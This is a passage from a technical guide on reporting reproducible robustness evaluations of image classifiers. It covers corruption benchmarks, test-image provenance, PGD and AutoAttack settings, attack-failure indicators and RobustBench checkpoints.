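| Fog severity | Ordinary model, in memory | Noise-trained model, in memory | Ordinary model, files | Noise-trained model, files |
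|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 60.4% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 59.5% | 53.8% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 51.3% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |

The ordinary model was better at every severity on images corrupted in memory, but on the image files the noise-trained model was slightly ahead at severities 1 and 2 and practically level at 3. Either version is valid, but the tester has to report which one they used. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats them as separate tests and lists 18 corruptions twice, once "in memory" and once "on disk".

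Releasing only the code would not have solved the problem. Ford and colleagues could not generate motion blur, snow or frost in memory because they had trouble installing some of the required software. CIFAR-10-C, the version for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, avoids the compression problem because its files store the pixel values without JPEG.

The name "ImageNet-C" also doesn't specify which part of the benchmark a tester used. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide several editions with different image sizes. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, uses only Gaussian noise and shot noise in its ImageNet-C test, and it omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. This choice is sensible and the paper states it, but the resulting score is not comparable with an average over all 75 versions.

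A tester who must resize or compress the altered images can measure the effect of this processing separately. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tested detectors of generated pictures this way, resizing and re-saving the images without making the change under study. This processing accounted for most of every detector's drop in performance. In a fog test, the equivalent control is to save the clean photographs the same way as the foggy ones.

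### Where the images come from

A second party's chance of getting the same files depends heavily on which of the four sources in IEEE 3129 the tester used:

| Source | Can a second party get the same files? | What the report should add |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Usually, while the dataset stays available | Edition, subset, file list and label file |
| Web crawling | Rarely, from the addresses alone | Search terms, dates and the location of saved copies |
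| Tester's own collection | Only if the tester shares them | Who may have access, and how long the tester will keep them |
| Test requester | The requester has them; outsiders need permission | The exact set that the requester delivered |

A public dataset is the best choice for a second party, though its images may already be processed. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a dataset for testing robustness, resized its images to 256 × 256 pixels with an antialiasing filter, according to its information sheet. It published the processing code but not the raw images, which remain at their original sources. A second party can therefore repeat a test on the released images, but has to find the originals to repeat the resizing.

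If the model's provider requested the test and supplied the images, the tester should ask whether the provider trained the model on any of them.

### Making the same images available

The easiest way to identify the test images exactly is to publish a list of them with checksums. A checksum is a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code that changes if the file changes even slightly. Each line of the list should contain the image's position, file name, label and checksum. A list of 10,000 images takes up only a megabyte or two. The tester can also print a checksum of the list itself in the report, so that nobody can later swap the list unnoticed.

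Someone with their own copy of ImageNet can use the list of checksums to confirm that they have the right files. But a checksum cannot restore a missing image, and a re-saved copy that looks identical will fail the check. A checksum also doesn't show what input the model received. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of different images that a particular resizing operation turns into exactly the same input. The more common problem is that two programs turn the same file into different inputs. To catch this, the tester can release the processed pixel values of about ten images. The second party should compare these with their own values number by number rather than by checksum, because harmless rounding differences would change the checksum.

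The advice from Zhang and colleagues to save attacked images also applies to random corruptions, provided that the file format is lossless. At 224 × 224 pixels, 10,000 colour images take up about 1.5 gigabytes before compression. Sixteen corruptions at five severities would need about 120 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible. Corrupted images are worth storing because they can also be used to test later models, whereas an attacked image is mainly a record of the test of one model.

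If the tester has to use JPEG, "saved as JPEG" is too vague. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) distinguishes six combinations of JPEG quality and colour resolution in its experiments. *Déjà VAE* is a good model for the record because it states the seed, the crop, the interpolation method, the program that saved the file, the JPEG quality (75) and the colour resolution.

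Privacy or copyright may prevent the tester from releasing the images, as with hospital scans or photographs of faces. A third party, such as a university archive or another laboratory, could then hold the images, run the second party's code on them and return only the scores. If the tester published the checksums at the time of the first test, the third party can show that it used the same files. For sensitive images, publishing only the checksum of the whole list is safer, because anyone with a copy of a photograph could look up its individual checksum and learn that it was in the set. The main drawback of using a third party is that the second party cannot look at the images the model got wrong, which is often how people discover bad labels or faulty processing.

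### Publishing the images or keeping them out of training data

Once test images are public, developers may train later models on them, either deliberately or unintentionally when collecting pictures from the web. Such a model may score well because it has learned the answers for those images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers to say clearly if they have done so, but a second party often has no way to check.

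The stable rankings in Recht and colleagues' study are somewhat reassuring, since they suggest that years of public use had not made the old test sets misleading. But the study was mainly about whether developers had tuned their models to the test scores, and it provides little evidence about recent models trained on huge collections of web images.

Publishing the images after a test cannot affect a checkpoint that already exists. It only helps anyone who wants to repeat the test of that checkpoint, but it puts tests of later models at risk. Testers should publish the images behind a reported score where the law allows, and keep a separate reserve for later models. They should also run the old model on the reserve, because the reserved images may be harder than the published ones.

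A reserve does not stay secret for long if the tester sends it to an outside service, because the provider receives every image and may keep it. Unless a contract forbids the provider to store the images or train on them, the tester should treat the reserve as used after the first test.

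## The attack settings and their values

Two laboratories with the same image files can still report very different robust accuracies if they run the attack differently. The entry "PGD, ε = 8/255" does not specify eight of the attack's settings. In one published case, changing two of them lowered a model's robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%.

### Projected gradient descent step by step

PGD became the most popular attack for testing classifiers after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train and to test their models. Each step computes

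x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

Here x(t) is the altered image after t steps and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and the attack moves every pixel value by the step size α in that direction.

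The projection Π then brings the image back within the permitted limits. Under the L∞ norm, it treats each pixel value separately, limiting its change to ε and keeping it within the valid range. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, α is 2 levels, and the attack keeps pushing a pixel value of 120 upwards. The value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection returns it to 128 after every later step. A pixel value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the top of the valid range.

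Under the L2 norm, the attack usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each entry, and the projection shrinks every entry of the change by the same factor. If the change has length 0.8 and ε is 0.5, that factor is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

The full record of a PGD test has nine settings:

| Setting | Example of an entry | Effect of a different value |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L∞ | Permits different changes, so the score can move either way |
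| Bound (ε) | 8/255, pixel values from 0 to 1 | A larger bound lowers robust accuracy |
| Step size (α) | 2/255 | Steps that are too small or too large raise it |
| Number of steps | 100 | Fewer steps usually raise it |
| Starting point | Uniformly random within the bound | A start at the original image can raise it |
| Restarts | 10; one success is enough | Fewer restarts raise it |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | An unsuitable loss raises it, sometimes to almost the clean accuracy |
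| Target | Any wrong label | Aiming at one random label usually raises it |
| Stopping rule | Return the first misclassified image | Returning the last image can raise it |

The norm and the bound define the claim. A poor choice of any other setting can only make the model look more robust than it is, because a weak attack misses harmful changes to the input. A second party who has to guess a missing value may therefore get a higher score than the original and wrongly conclude that the model is better than reported.

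### The bound needs a norm and a scale

If a report gives "ε = 0.5" without a norm, the second party could run either of two very different tests. Under the L2 norm, on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that spreads the change evenly can move each value by only about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. Under the L∞ norm, an attack can move every value by half the range. Carlini and colleagues point out that this is enough to turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

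The scale of the pixel values matters just as much. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses values from 0 to 255, so its bounds of 16 and 76.5 are equivalent to about 0.063 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second party who enters "8" into a program that expects values from 0 to 1 lets the attack replace the image with any other, and will probably notice when accuracy collapses. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the program expects values from 0 to 255 and the tester enters 8/255, the attack can change each value by only 3% of one brightness level, so it fails on nearly every image and the model appears extremely robust.

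Rounding causes a smaller problem, which a report can avoid by writing the bound as a fraction. The fraction 8/255 is 0.03137, so a printed "0.031" could be a rounded 8/255 or the exact value the tester entered. Even *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) prints "ε = 0.031" for one of its tests. For an attack that works with decimal numbers, the two bounds differ by only about 1%. But 0.031 is 7.9 brightness levels, so an attack that saves its images as whole-number pixel values can change each value by at most seven levels instead of eight. A script that checks saved images against 0.031 would also reject any image changed by the full 8/255.

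### How far the attack can get

Suppose a tester reports ε = 8/255, a step size of 1/255 and 5 steps from the original image. Five steps can change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so the attack cannot reach most of the changes that the stated bound permits. The result is evidence about a bound of 5/255 at most, and it is weak evidence even for that bound, because a pixel value changes by the full 5/255 only if the gradient has the same sign at every step. A single reversal leaves the change at 3/255.

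With N steps from the original image, the furthest that any value can move is

the smaller of ε and N × α.

A random start helps only partly. A pixel value that starts at a random point between −8 and +8 levels from the original can reach +8 in five steps only if it starts at +3 or higher, a chance of 5 in 16. The attack can get from any starting point to any permitted value only if N × α is at least 2ε, which here takes at least 16 steps.

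The same limit can distort a plot of robust accuracy against ε. If the tester increases ε but the attack still starts at the original image and takes 10 steps of 1/255, the curve becomes flat beyond 10/255 because the attack cannot change any pixel by more than that. A reader could mistake the flat part for robustness to larger changes.

Readers can check the limit if a report gives all three numbers and the starting point, but passing this check is a very low standard. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with ε = 8/255 and a step of one brightness level generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, meaning that further steps no longer help. Attacks on some defences have needed a million. The researchers recommend doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack does not succeed more often.

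That test can also mislead if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes. The loss tended to level off after a few steps, below the highest value that another attack reached. A tester who doubled the steps at one of those sizes would have seen little change and might have concluded that the attack was as strong as possible. It is safer to try several step sizes and report all of them, along with how the tester chose the final one.

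### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known early example of a result that depended on attack settings comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The paper proposed a defence that trains a classifier to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. Logits are the raw scores for each label before the classifier converts them to probabilities. The paper claimed the best accuracy of the time under both white-box and black-box attacks.

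Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, re-evaluated the defence on ImageNet at the original bound of 16/255. The claimed accuracy was 27.9%, against 1.5% for the training method of Mądry and colleagues. They began with the defence's evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD, ran it for up to 1,000 steps, and measured an accuracy of 0.6%.

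Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released, so the test was not an exact repeat. The 0.6% result therefore shows only that the released model was not robust. The unreleased models could have been much better, though this is unlikely.

Mosbach and colleagues looked at the settings more systematically. They tested logit pairing, a cheaper method from the same paper called logit squeezing (which penalises large logits), and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. The data came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a reduced version of ImageNet called Tiny ImageNet. For each model they kept the same 1,000 images and the same bound, and made the attack stronger in two stages:

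| Dataset and training method | Common PGD settings | Larger step, more steps | Restarts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

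On MNIST, the common settings were 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels each. The first stage changed these to 200 steps of 50 levels, and the second repeated the attack from 10,000 random starting points. On the other datasets, the first stage changed the settings from 10 steps of 2 levels to 400 steps of 4 levels, and the second used 100 restarts. Because the first stage changed both the number of steps and their size, the table doesn't show the effect of each change separately.

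The common MNIST settings would have passed the reach check for a start at the original image, since 40 steps of 2.55 add up to 102 and the bound was 76.5. They still overstated the robustness of the logit-squeezing model by more than 65 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the settings also reversed the ranking of two models. The logit-pairing model looked better than the adversarially trained one under the weaker attack but much worse under the strongest. Kannan and colleagues had released the logit-pairing model, whereas Mosbach and colleagues had trained the other from scratch, so the difference between the two may not be due to the methods alone.

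On MNIST, a model that combined logit pairing with partial adversarial training kept 89.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, against 88.2% without logit pairing. That gain is far smaller than originally claimed, and Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether logit pairing had made the model more robust or had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

The number of restarts matters a lot for some models because only a few starting points lead to a harmful change. If a random start has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on an image, the chance that at least one start succeeds is about 10% with 100 starts and nearly 100% with 10,000. For other models, restarts change very little. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around several images and found that the final losses were close together. A tester cannot know in advance which kind of model they have, so both the number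 of restarts and the gain from the last few belong in the report.

### The loss and the target

The attack tries to increase a loss that the tester chooses. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is tiny, and the computer may round it to zero.

Suppose a classifier's logit for the correct label is 5 points above the next one. If its developer multiplies every logit by 100, the lead becomes 500 points, and the probability of the second label shrinks to about 10^−217, which computers usually round to zero in this kind of calculation. The classifier still gives the same answer to every image, but the attack no longer has a direction to move in, so the classifier appears to withstand it even on an image that the attack could have altered successfully before.

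Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on the original model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD worked far better after they divided the logits by a constant, which cannot change the model's predictions.

They proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third).

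Each z is a logit, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. With logits of 10, 8 and 4, where the first label is correct, DLR is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves DLR unchanged. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under one version of PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with DLR loss.

Whether DLR or cross-entropy gives the stronger attack depends on the defence. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, used both losses with the same attack on several defences. A model trained by defensive distillation, which makes its probabilities extremely confident, had 99% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the DLR attack. A defence that rejects suspicious images had 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. The report should therefore name the loss, and the tester should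 preferably try more than one.

The tester must also state whether the attack aims for any wrong label or a chosen one, and how the chosen label is selected. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released logit-pairing model and measured 0.6% accuracy when targeting a random label and 0.1% when accepting any wrong label. The targeted attack produced the chosen label for 98.6% of images. The classifier gave a different wrong label for about 0.8%, so a second party cannot calculate the accuracy by subtracting the success rate from 100%.

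Carlini and colleagues warn that targeting each wrong label in turn can work better in practice than accepting any wrong label, because a targeted attack raises the score of one particular label instead of only lowering the score of the correct one. In theory, accepting any wrong label should make the attack easier.

### Which image the attack returns

A PGD attack can succeed partway through its run but fail by the end. For example, an image may be misclassified after step 30 but classified correctly after step 40, when the program stops. If the program returns only the last image, the tester counts the attack as a failure.

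Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries of the time returned the last image the attack produced, even if an earlier one had succeeded. They tested the k-winners-take-all defence on 100 images with its original attack, which left an accuracy of 67%. For 23% of the images, the attack had found a successful change and then discarded it. Returning the best image alone would have reduced the accuracy to about 44%.

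The stopping rule also covers whether the search ends as soon as the classifier errs. Some programs stop there, which saves time and is enough if the tester only wants to count errors. A tester who wants to use the images against another model may prefer to continue, because an image that the first model gets wrong with high confidence is more likely to fool a second one.

A report can state all nine settings in one sentence: "We ran PGD under the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, using 100 steps of 2/255, 10 uniformly random starts and cross-entropy loss, counted any wrong label as a success, and returned the first misclassified image."

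### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not need to choose most of these values. They argued that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist had produced poor evaluations, because no available procedure was reliable without tuning for each new defence.

AutoAttack runs four attacks:

| Attack | Information it uses | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 100 steps |
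| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 100 steps for each of 9 target labels |
| FAB | Gradients | 100 steps for each of 9 target labels |
| Square Attack | The model's outputs only | One run of 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks whether to halve it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

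The tester still has to state the norm, ε, the images and the model. The software version is also necessary, because the name "AutoAttack" does not fully determine the procedure. Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each gradient-based attack in their introduction, but their detailed description gives no random restarts for the first one. They also describe a slower variant called AutoAttack+. The fixed setting of nine target labels covers every wrong answer on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, so the search is less exhaustive on ImageNet.

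In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most from leading conferences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. These independent tests, all run with a single procedure, show how much of the robustness published at the time came from weak attacks. Auto-PGD alone also did better than the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models when all used cross-entropy. The models on which it did worse mostly had misleading gradients.

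### What a fixed attack can miss

Carlini and colleagues had already objected to default settings in 2019, because developers choose defaults that work against existing defences and a new defence may happen to disrupt exactly those settings. Croce and Hein accept this limit and recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Ensemble Everything Everywhere illustrates the limit, since it did well under AutoAttack but very badly under an attack designed for it.

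Pintor and colleagues looked for signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons. They defined six indicators that a program can calculate from the attack's own run:

- The model returns no usable gradient.
- The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny neighbourhood of the image.
- The attack finds a successful change but returns an unsuccessful one.
- The loss is still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps.
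- The changed image fools the surrogate but not the target.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

They then re-ran the original attacks on seven defences, most of which were already known to have faulty evaluations, and repaired the problems that the indicators had found. Each score comes from 100 images:

| Defence | Main repair | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
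| Ensemble diversity | 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Averaged gradients, best image returned, more steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Averaged gradients, best image returned, more steps | 32% | 0% |
| Defensive distillation | Loss calculated from logits | 95% | 1% |
| Detector of attacked images | 100 steps instead of 50, normalised gradients | 77% | 1% |
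| JPEG compression | Attack includes the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | More steps, loss that avoids the "reject" answer | 75% | 3% |

The repair for ensemble diversity changed only the number of steps, and the repair for defensive distillation changed only how the attack calculated its loss. The other five repairs combined several changes. Because the defences were chosen for their known faults, the size of the drops does not show how common such errors are.

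Auto-PGD fixed some of these failures on its own. It reduced accuracy to 0% on ensemble diversity with either loss. But it left 28% accuracy on k-winners-take-all with its better loss, compared with 9% for the repaired attack, and 12% on random input transformations, compared with 0%. These figures are for Auto-PGD alone, and the full AutoAttack might have done better.

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer models from leading conferences. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even when it could change them without limit. Such failures must be technical, because an unlimited change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck. The researchers called the evaluations unreliable because of these failures, but they did not show that a better attack would lower the scores. They also point out that a different attack may still succeed even if none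 of the indicators shows a problem.

The indicators fit in a small table that gives the percentage of images that triggered each one. A second party could then see whether the original attack had problems before repeating it.

### Tuning the attack to each model

Instead of using fixed settings, a tester can let a program search for the best ones. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) does this for an attack that looks for the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it. The tester can then calculate robust accuracy at every value of ε from a single run. For each model, the program compared 12 combinations of loss, search method and step-size schedule, with 32 trials per combination to choose the remaining values.

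Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attacks on 12 strong models from RobustBench, using 1,000 images not used in the tuning. The best tuned attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the default settings. Compared with the better version of Auto-PGD, it ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. The largest improvement was on a small CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy was 63.5% under the default attack, 61.0% under Auto-PGD and 59.6% under the tuned attack.

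These differences are far smaller than those for logit squeezing or k-winners-take-all, probably because all 12 models used some form of adversarial training, which tends to leave gradients an attack can use. The adversarially trained MNIST model of Mosbach and colleagues also lost only about seven points under a vastly stronger attack. But even two points can change the order of a leaderboard where the top models are close.

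A report must record more settings for a tuned attack. For the small CIFAR-10 model, the best configuration had an initial step size of 0.0533, a momentum of 0.7285 and two other tuned values, and every other model had its own set. A second party needs these final values to re-run the attack, and also needs the search ranges, the number of trials and the tuning images to repeat the tuning.

Tuning the settings on the test images would not invalidate a successful attack, because every harmful change it finds is real. But the choice of which result to publish matters. A developer who tries 20 settings and reports the highest robust accuracy has chosen the weakest attack. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report how they chose the settings, which makes such selection easier to spot.

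More recent work still finds gaps in standard procedures. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) surveys nine sources and presents a program with more than 50 attacks. It reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can produce misleading gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. If so, attack settings that suit one TRADES checkpoint may be too weak for another.

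Talluri's preprint reports both findings second-hand and is not always accurate. It states that AutoAttack revealed overestimates of more than 10 points "in most cases", but Croce and Hein counted such overestimates in 13 of more than 50 models. The preprint's own program chooses attacks partly from a memory of earlier runs. Anyone who uses such a program should release the log of the attacks it selected, since a second party with an empty memory might get a different sequence.

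### Transfer attacks, query attacks and randomised defences

For a transfer attack, the report needs the surrogate's architecture and exact weights, along with all the settings of the attack on it. Pintor and colleagues attacked a model protected by JPEG compression, using the same model without the compression as the surrogate. The target kept 74% accuracy under the original attack, which stops at the smallest harmful change to the input. It kept 70% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 51% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. All three attacks used the same surrogate, so a report that identified only the surrogate would not have let a second party repeat the test.

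When AutoAttack finds no change that fools the surrogate, it returns the original image. The tester therefore can't try the failed changes on the target, even though one of them might have fooled it.

For a query attack, the report must state both the query budget and what the target returns. A service may return a probability for every label, probabilities for the top few, or only the top label. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell whether a small change helped, but one who sees only labels can't tell until the label changes, and usually needs many more queries. Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries per image are not unusual, which is 20 times the fixed budget of AutoAttack's Square Attack. If the service rounds its probabilities, the number of decimal places is also worth recording, because rounding hides small improvements.

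An attack that uses a lot of computation is not necessarily strong. On the MNIST model with logit squeezing, Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from many slightly altered copies of the image. It used 8,192 copies at each of 200 steps, or about 1.6 million per image, and reduced accuracy to 54.1%. One 200-step run of PGD, which uses the real gradients, reduced it to 39.0%.

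Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, for example by shifting or resizing it slightly. The gradient then changes from one call to the next, and the attack has to average it:

average gradient = (1/m) × the sum of the gradients from m random draws.

The report must give m, the number of draws averaged. Random error in the average falls with the square root of m, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of the error from one draw but take 100 times as much computation. Against k-winners-take-all, which is not random but has very erratic gradients, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 slightly altered copies of each image. With that many copies, a 100-step attack needs 200,000 gradient calculations per image.

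Randomness also affects the final check. Suppose a model misclassifies an altered image in 30% of its random draws. If the tester classifies the image once, the attack has a 30% chance of success. If the tester classifies it ten times and counts any error, the chance is 97%. If more than half of the ten answers must be wrong, the chance is about 5%. The report should therefore state the number of draws used in the search, the number used in the check, and the rule for combining the answers. Talluri suggests at least 50 draws for evaluations of randomised defences, after 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests of one popular type of defence had used too few.

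### The numbers behind a corruption severity

Corruptions need no step size or loss, but "severity 3" is a label for a number set in the code, and that number can vary between laboratories. For example, two laboratories could both truthfully report "Gaussian noise, severity 3" when one used a standard deviation of 0.08, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the other used 0.18. The noise would shift about 21% of the pixel values by more than a tenth of the full range in the first test, and about 58% in the second.

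The numbers to report depend on the corruption. For noise, the tester should give the standard deviation and how the program handles values outside the valid range. For blur, the tester should give the shape and width of the filter in pixels, together with the image size, since a five-pixel blur does far more damage to a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image than to a 224-pixel ImageNet crop. For JPEG compression, the tester should give the quality setting, and for a mask, the share of the picture it covers and how the program places it. Fog usually has at least two numbers, one for its density and one for how uneven it is.

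If the tester used an existing benchmark without changes, the report can give the benchmark's name, edition and version instead of this list, as long as the code containing the values remains available.

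## The tested model and the software

A second party can copy every attack setting and still get a different score if they attack a different model or run the attack with a different program. The report must therefore identify the exact model and program used.

### Why the checkpoint is necessary

A neural network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. The training recipe covers choices such as the data, the loss and the length of training. Together they do not determine the weights, the millions of numbers that training produces. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models.

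Models with the same architecture can differ enormously. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, introduced a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers and a collection of their checkpoints. On the page for the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues list these five CIFAR-10 models among others. All have the architecture WideResNet-28-10, and the attacks used ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm:

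| Main feature of the training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Pre-training on other data | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| Additional unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Computer-generated images | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| A modified loss | 92.16% | 67.73% |

Naming the paper as well as the architecture may not be enough to identify the model. One 2020 paper has two WideResNet-70-16 models on the list. The one trained with extra data has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, and the other has 57.14%. Another paper has two entries that share an architecture, with robust accuracies of 61.56% and 62.54%. The entry with 62.54% is labeled "ema", which usually means that its weights are a running average taken during training.

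A second party who retrains the model from the recipe is testing a new model. If the new model is less robust, the original claim may have been wrong, or the retraining may have gone badly. Only the original checkpoint can settle the question, which is why the dispute over adversarial logit pairing stayed partly open.

The second party also needs the code that turns the weights into a working classifier. One 2020 model in the RobustBench software normalises the colours inside the model. Someone who loaded its weights into a standard network would leave out this step and feed the first layer numbers on the wrong scale. Another common mistake is to leave the network in training mode. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which uses stored averages during testing. During training it uses the averages of the current group of images, so the answer for one image can depend on which others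 the program processes with it.

Measuring clean accuracy takes little computation and can reveal such mistakes. The RobustBench software includes a test that compares each model's clean accuracy on 10,000 images with a stored value. For the model trained with unlabelled images, the stored value is 89.69%, or 8,969 correct answers. A second party who also gets 8,969 almost certainly has the right weights and processing, but one who gets 8,700 should find the fault before starting the attack.

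### Defences around the classifier

Many defences add a component to the classifier, such as a filter that cleans each image before it is classified, so the classifier's checkpoint is only part of the tested system.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Only four had complete source code available at the time. The researchers re-implemented the defences and attacked each one under the threat model that its own paper had stated:

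| Defence | What it adds to the classifier | Complete source code | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing (it changes the training) | Yes | 47% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A detector of attacked images | Yes | 5% |
| Input transformations | Steps such as rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | Yes | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | A random change of size and border | Yes | 0% |
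| Thermometer encoding | A conversion of each pixel value into zeros and ones | No | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of some signals inside the network | No | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A second network that makes the image more typical | No | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | A second network that replaces the image with a generated likeness | No | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing (it changes the training) | No | 15% |

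The percentages are not comparable across defences, because the datasets and bounds differ. The new attacks completely defeated six defences and partly defeated Defense-GAN. They did not refute the claims for the two kinds of adversarial training, though the original claim for the cascade version was only 16%.

Withholding code did not make a defence safe, but it made the result of an attack harder to interpret, because the attack was run on a rebuilt version. Athalye and colleagues handled this problem best in their test of thermometer encoding. They rebuilt a version that also used adversarial training, ran the original attack on it and reproduced the published accuracy of 80%. Their own attack then reduced the accuracy to 30%. Because the rebuilt defence had first matched the published result, a faulty rebuild is unlikely to explain the drop.

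The re-evaluation of PixelDefend replaced the original second network, a PixelCNN, with a newer type because a trained copy was available. The substitution probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%, but a public copy of the original network would have removed the doubt.

Complete source code may still lack something the test needs. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality had complete code, but the researchers who tested it had to obtain one trained detector from its developers and train another themselves. A defence that rebuilds images from clean patches also needs its collection of patches. A report on such a defence should list every trained component with its own checkpoint, and any data the defence uses when it classifies an image.

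### RobustBench and its current state

RobustBench is the closest the field has to a shared store of tested models. A second party can download a checkpoint by name and repeat the standard AutoAttack test with one command. Croce and colleagues also run the test independently of the people who submit the model. In one of their records, the model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 58%, and AutoAttack measured 53.42%.

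RobustBench generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, use no randomness and do not run a search while classifying an image, because AutoAttack is unreliable on other models. These rules would exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN, so the defences with the most code around the classifier are largely missing from the collection.

The original paper described more than 120 evaluations and more than 80 downloadable models. In May 2026 the software page listed 76 CIFAR-10 models for L∞ attacks alone, including one with no defence. The best had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the newest came from 2024 papers. As of the end of August 2025, the code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. The collection remains useful, but there is little sign that new models are being added.

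The checkpoints are on Google Drive, and Croce and colleagues warn that automatic downloads may fail with the stable version of the software. They recommend installing the latest code instead, but two people who follow that advice a year apart may install different programs. Developers can also submit models privately. These appear on the leaderboard, but outsiders can't download them or repeat the test.

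A tester who uses RobustBench should keep a copy of the checkpoint and publish its checksum. The software finds each checkpoint by its Google Drive identifier, which does not prove that the file's contents are unchanged.

### Services that can change without notice

A tester who uses a model through an API cannot save its checkpoint, and the provider can replace the model without telling anyone. The provider can also send some requests to a new version and the rest to the old one while it compares them.

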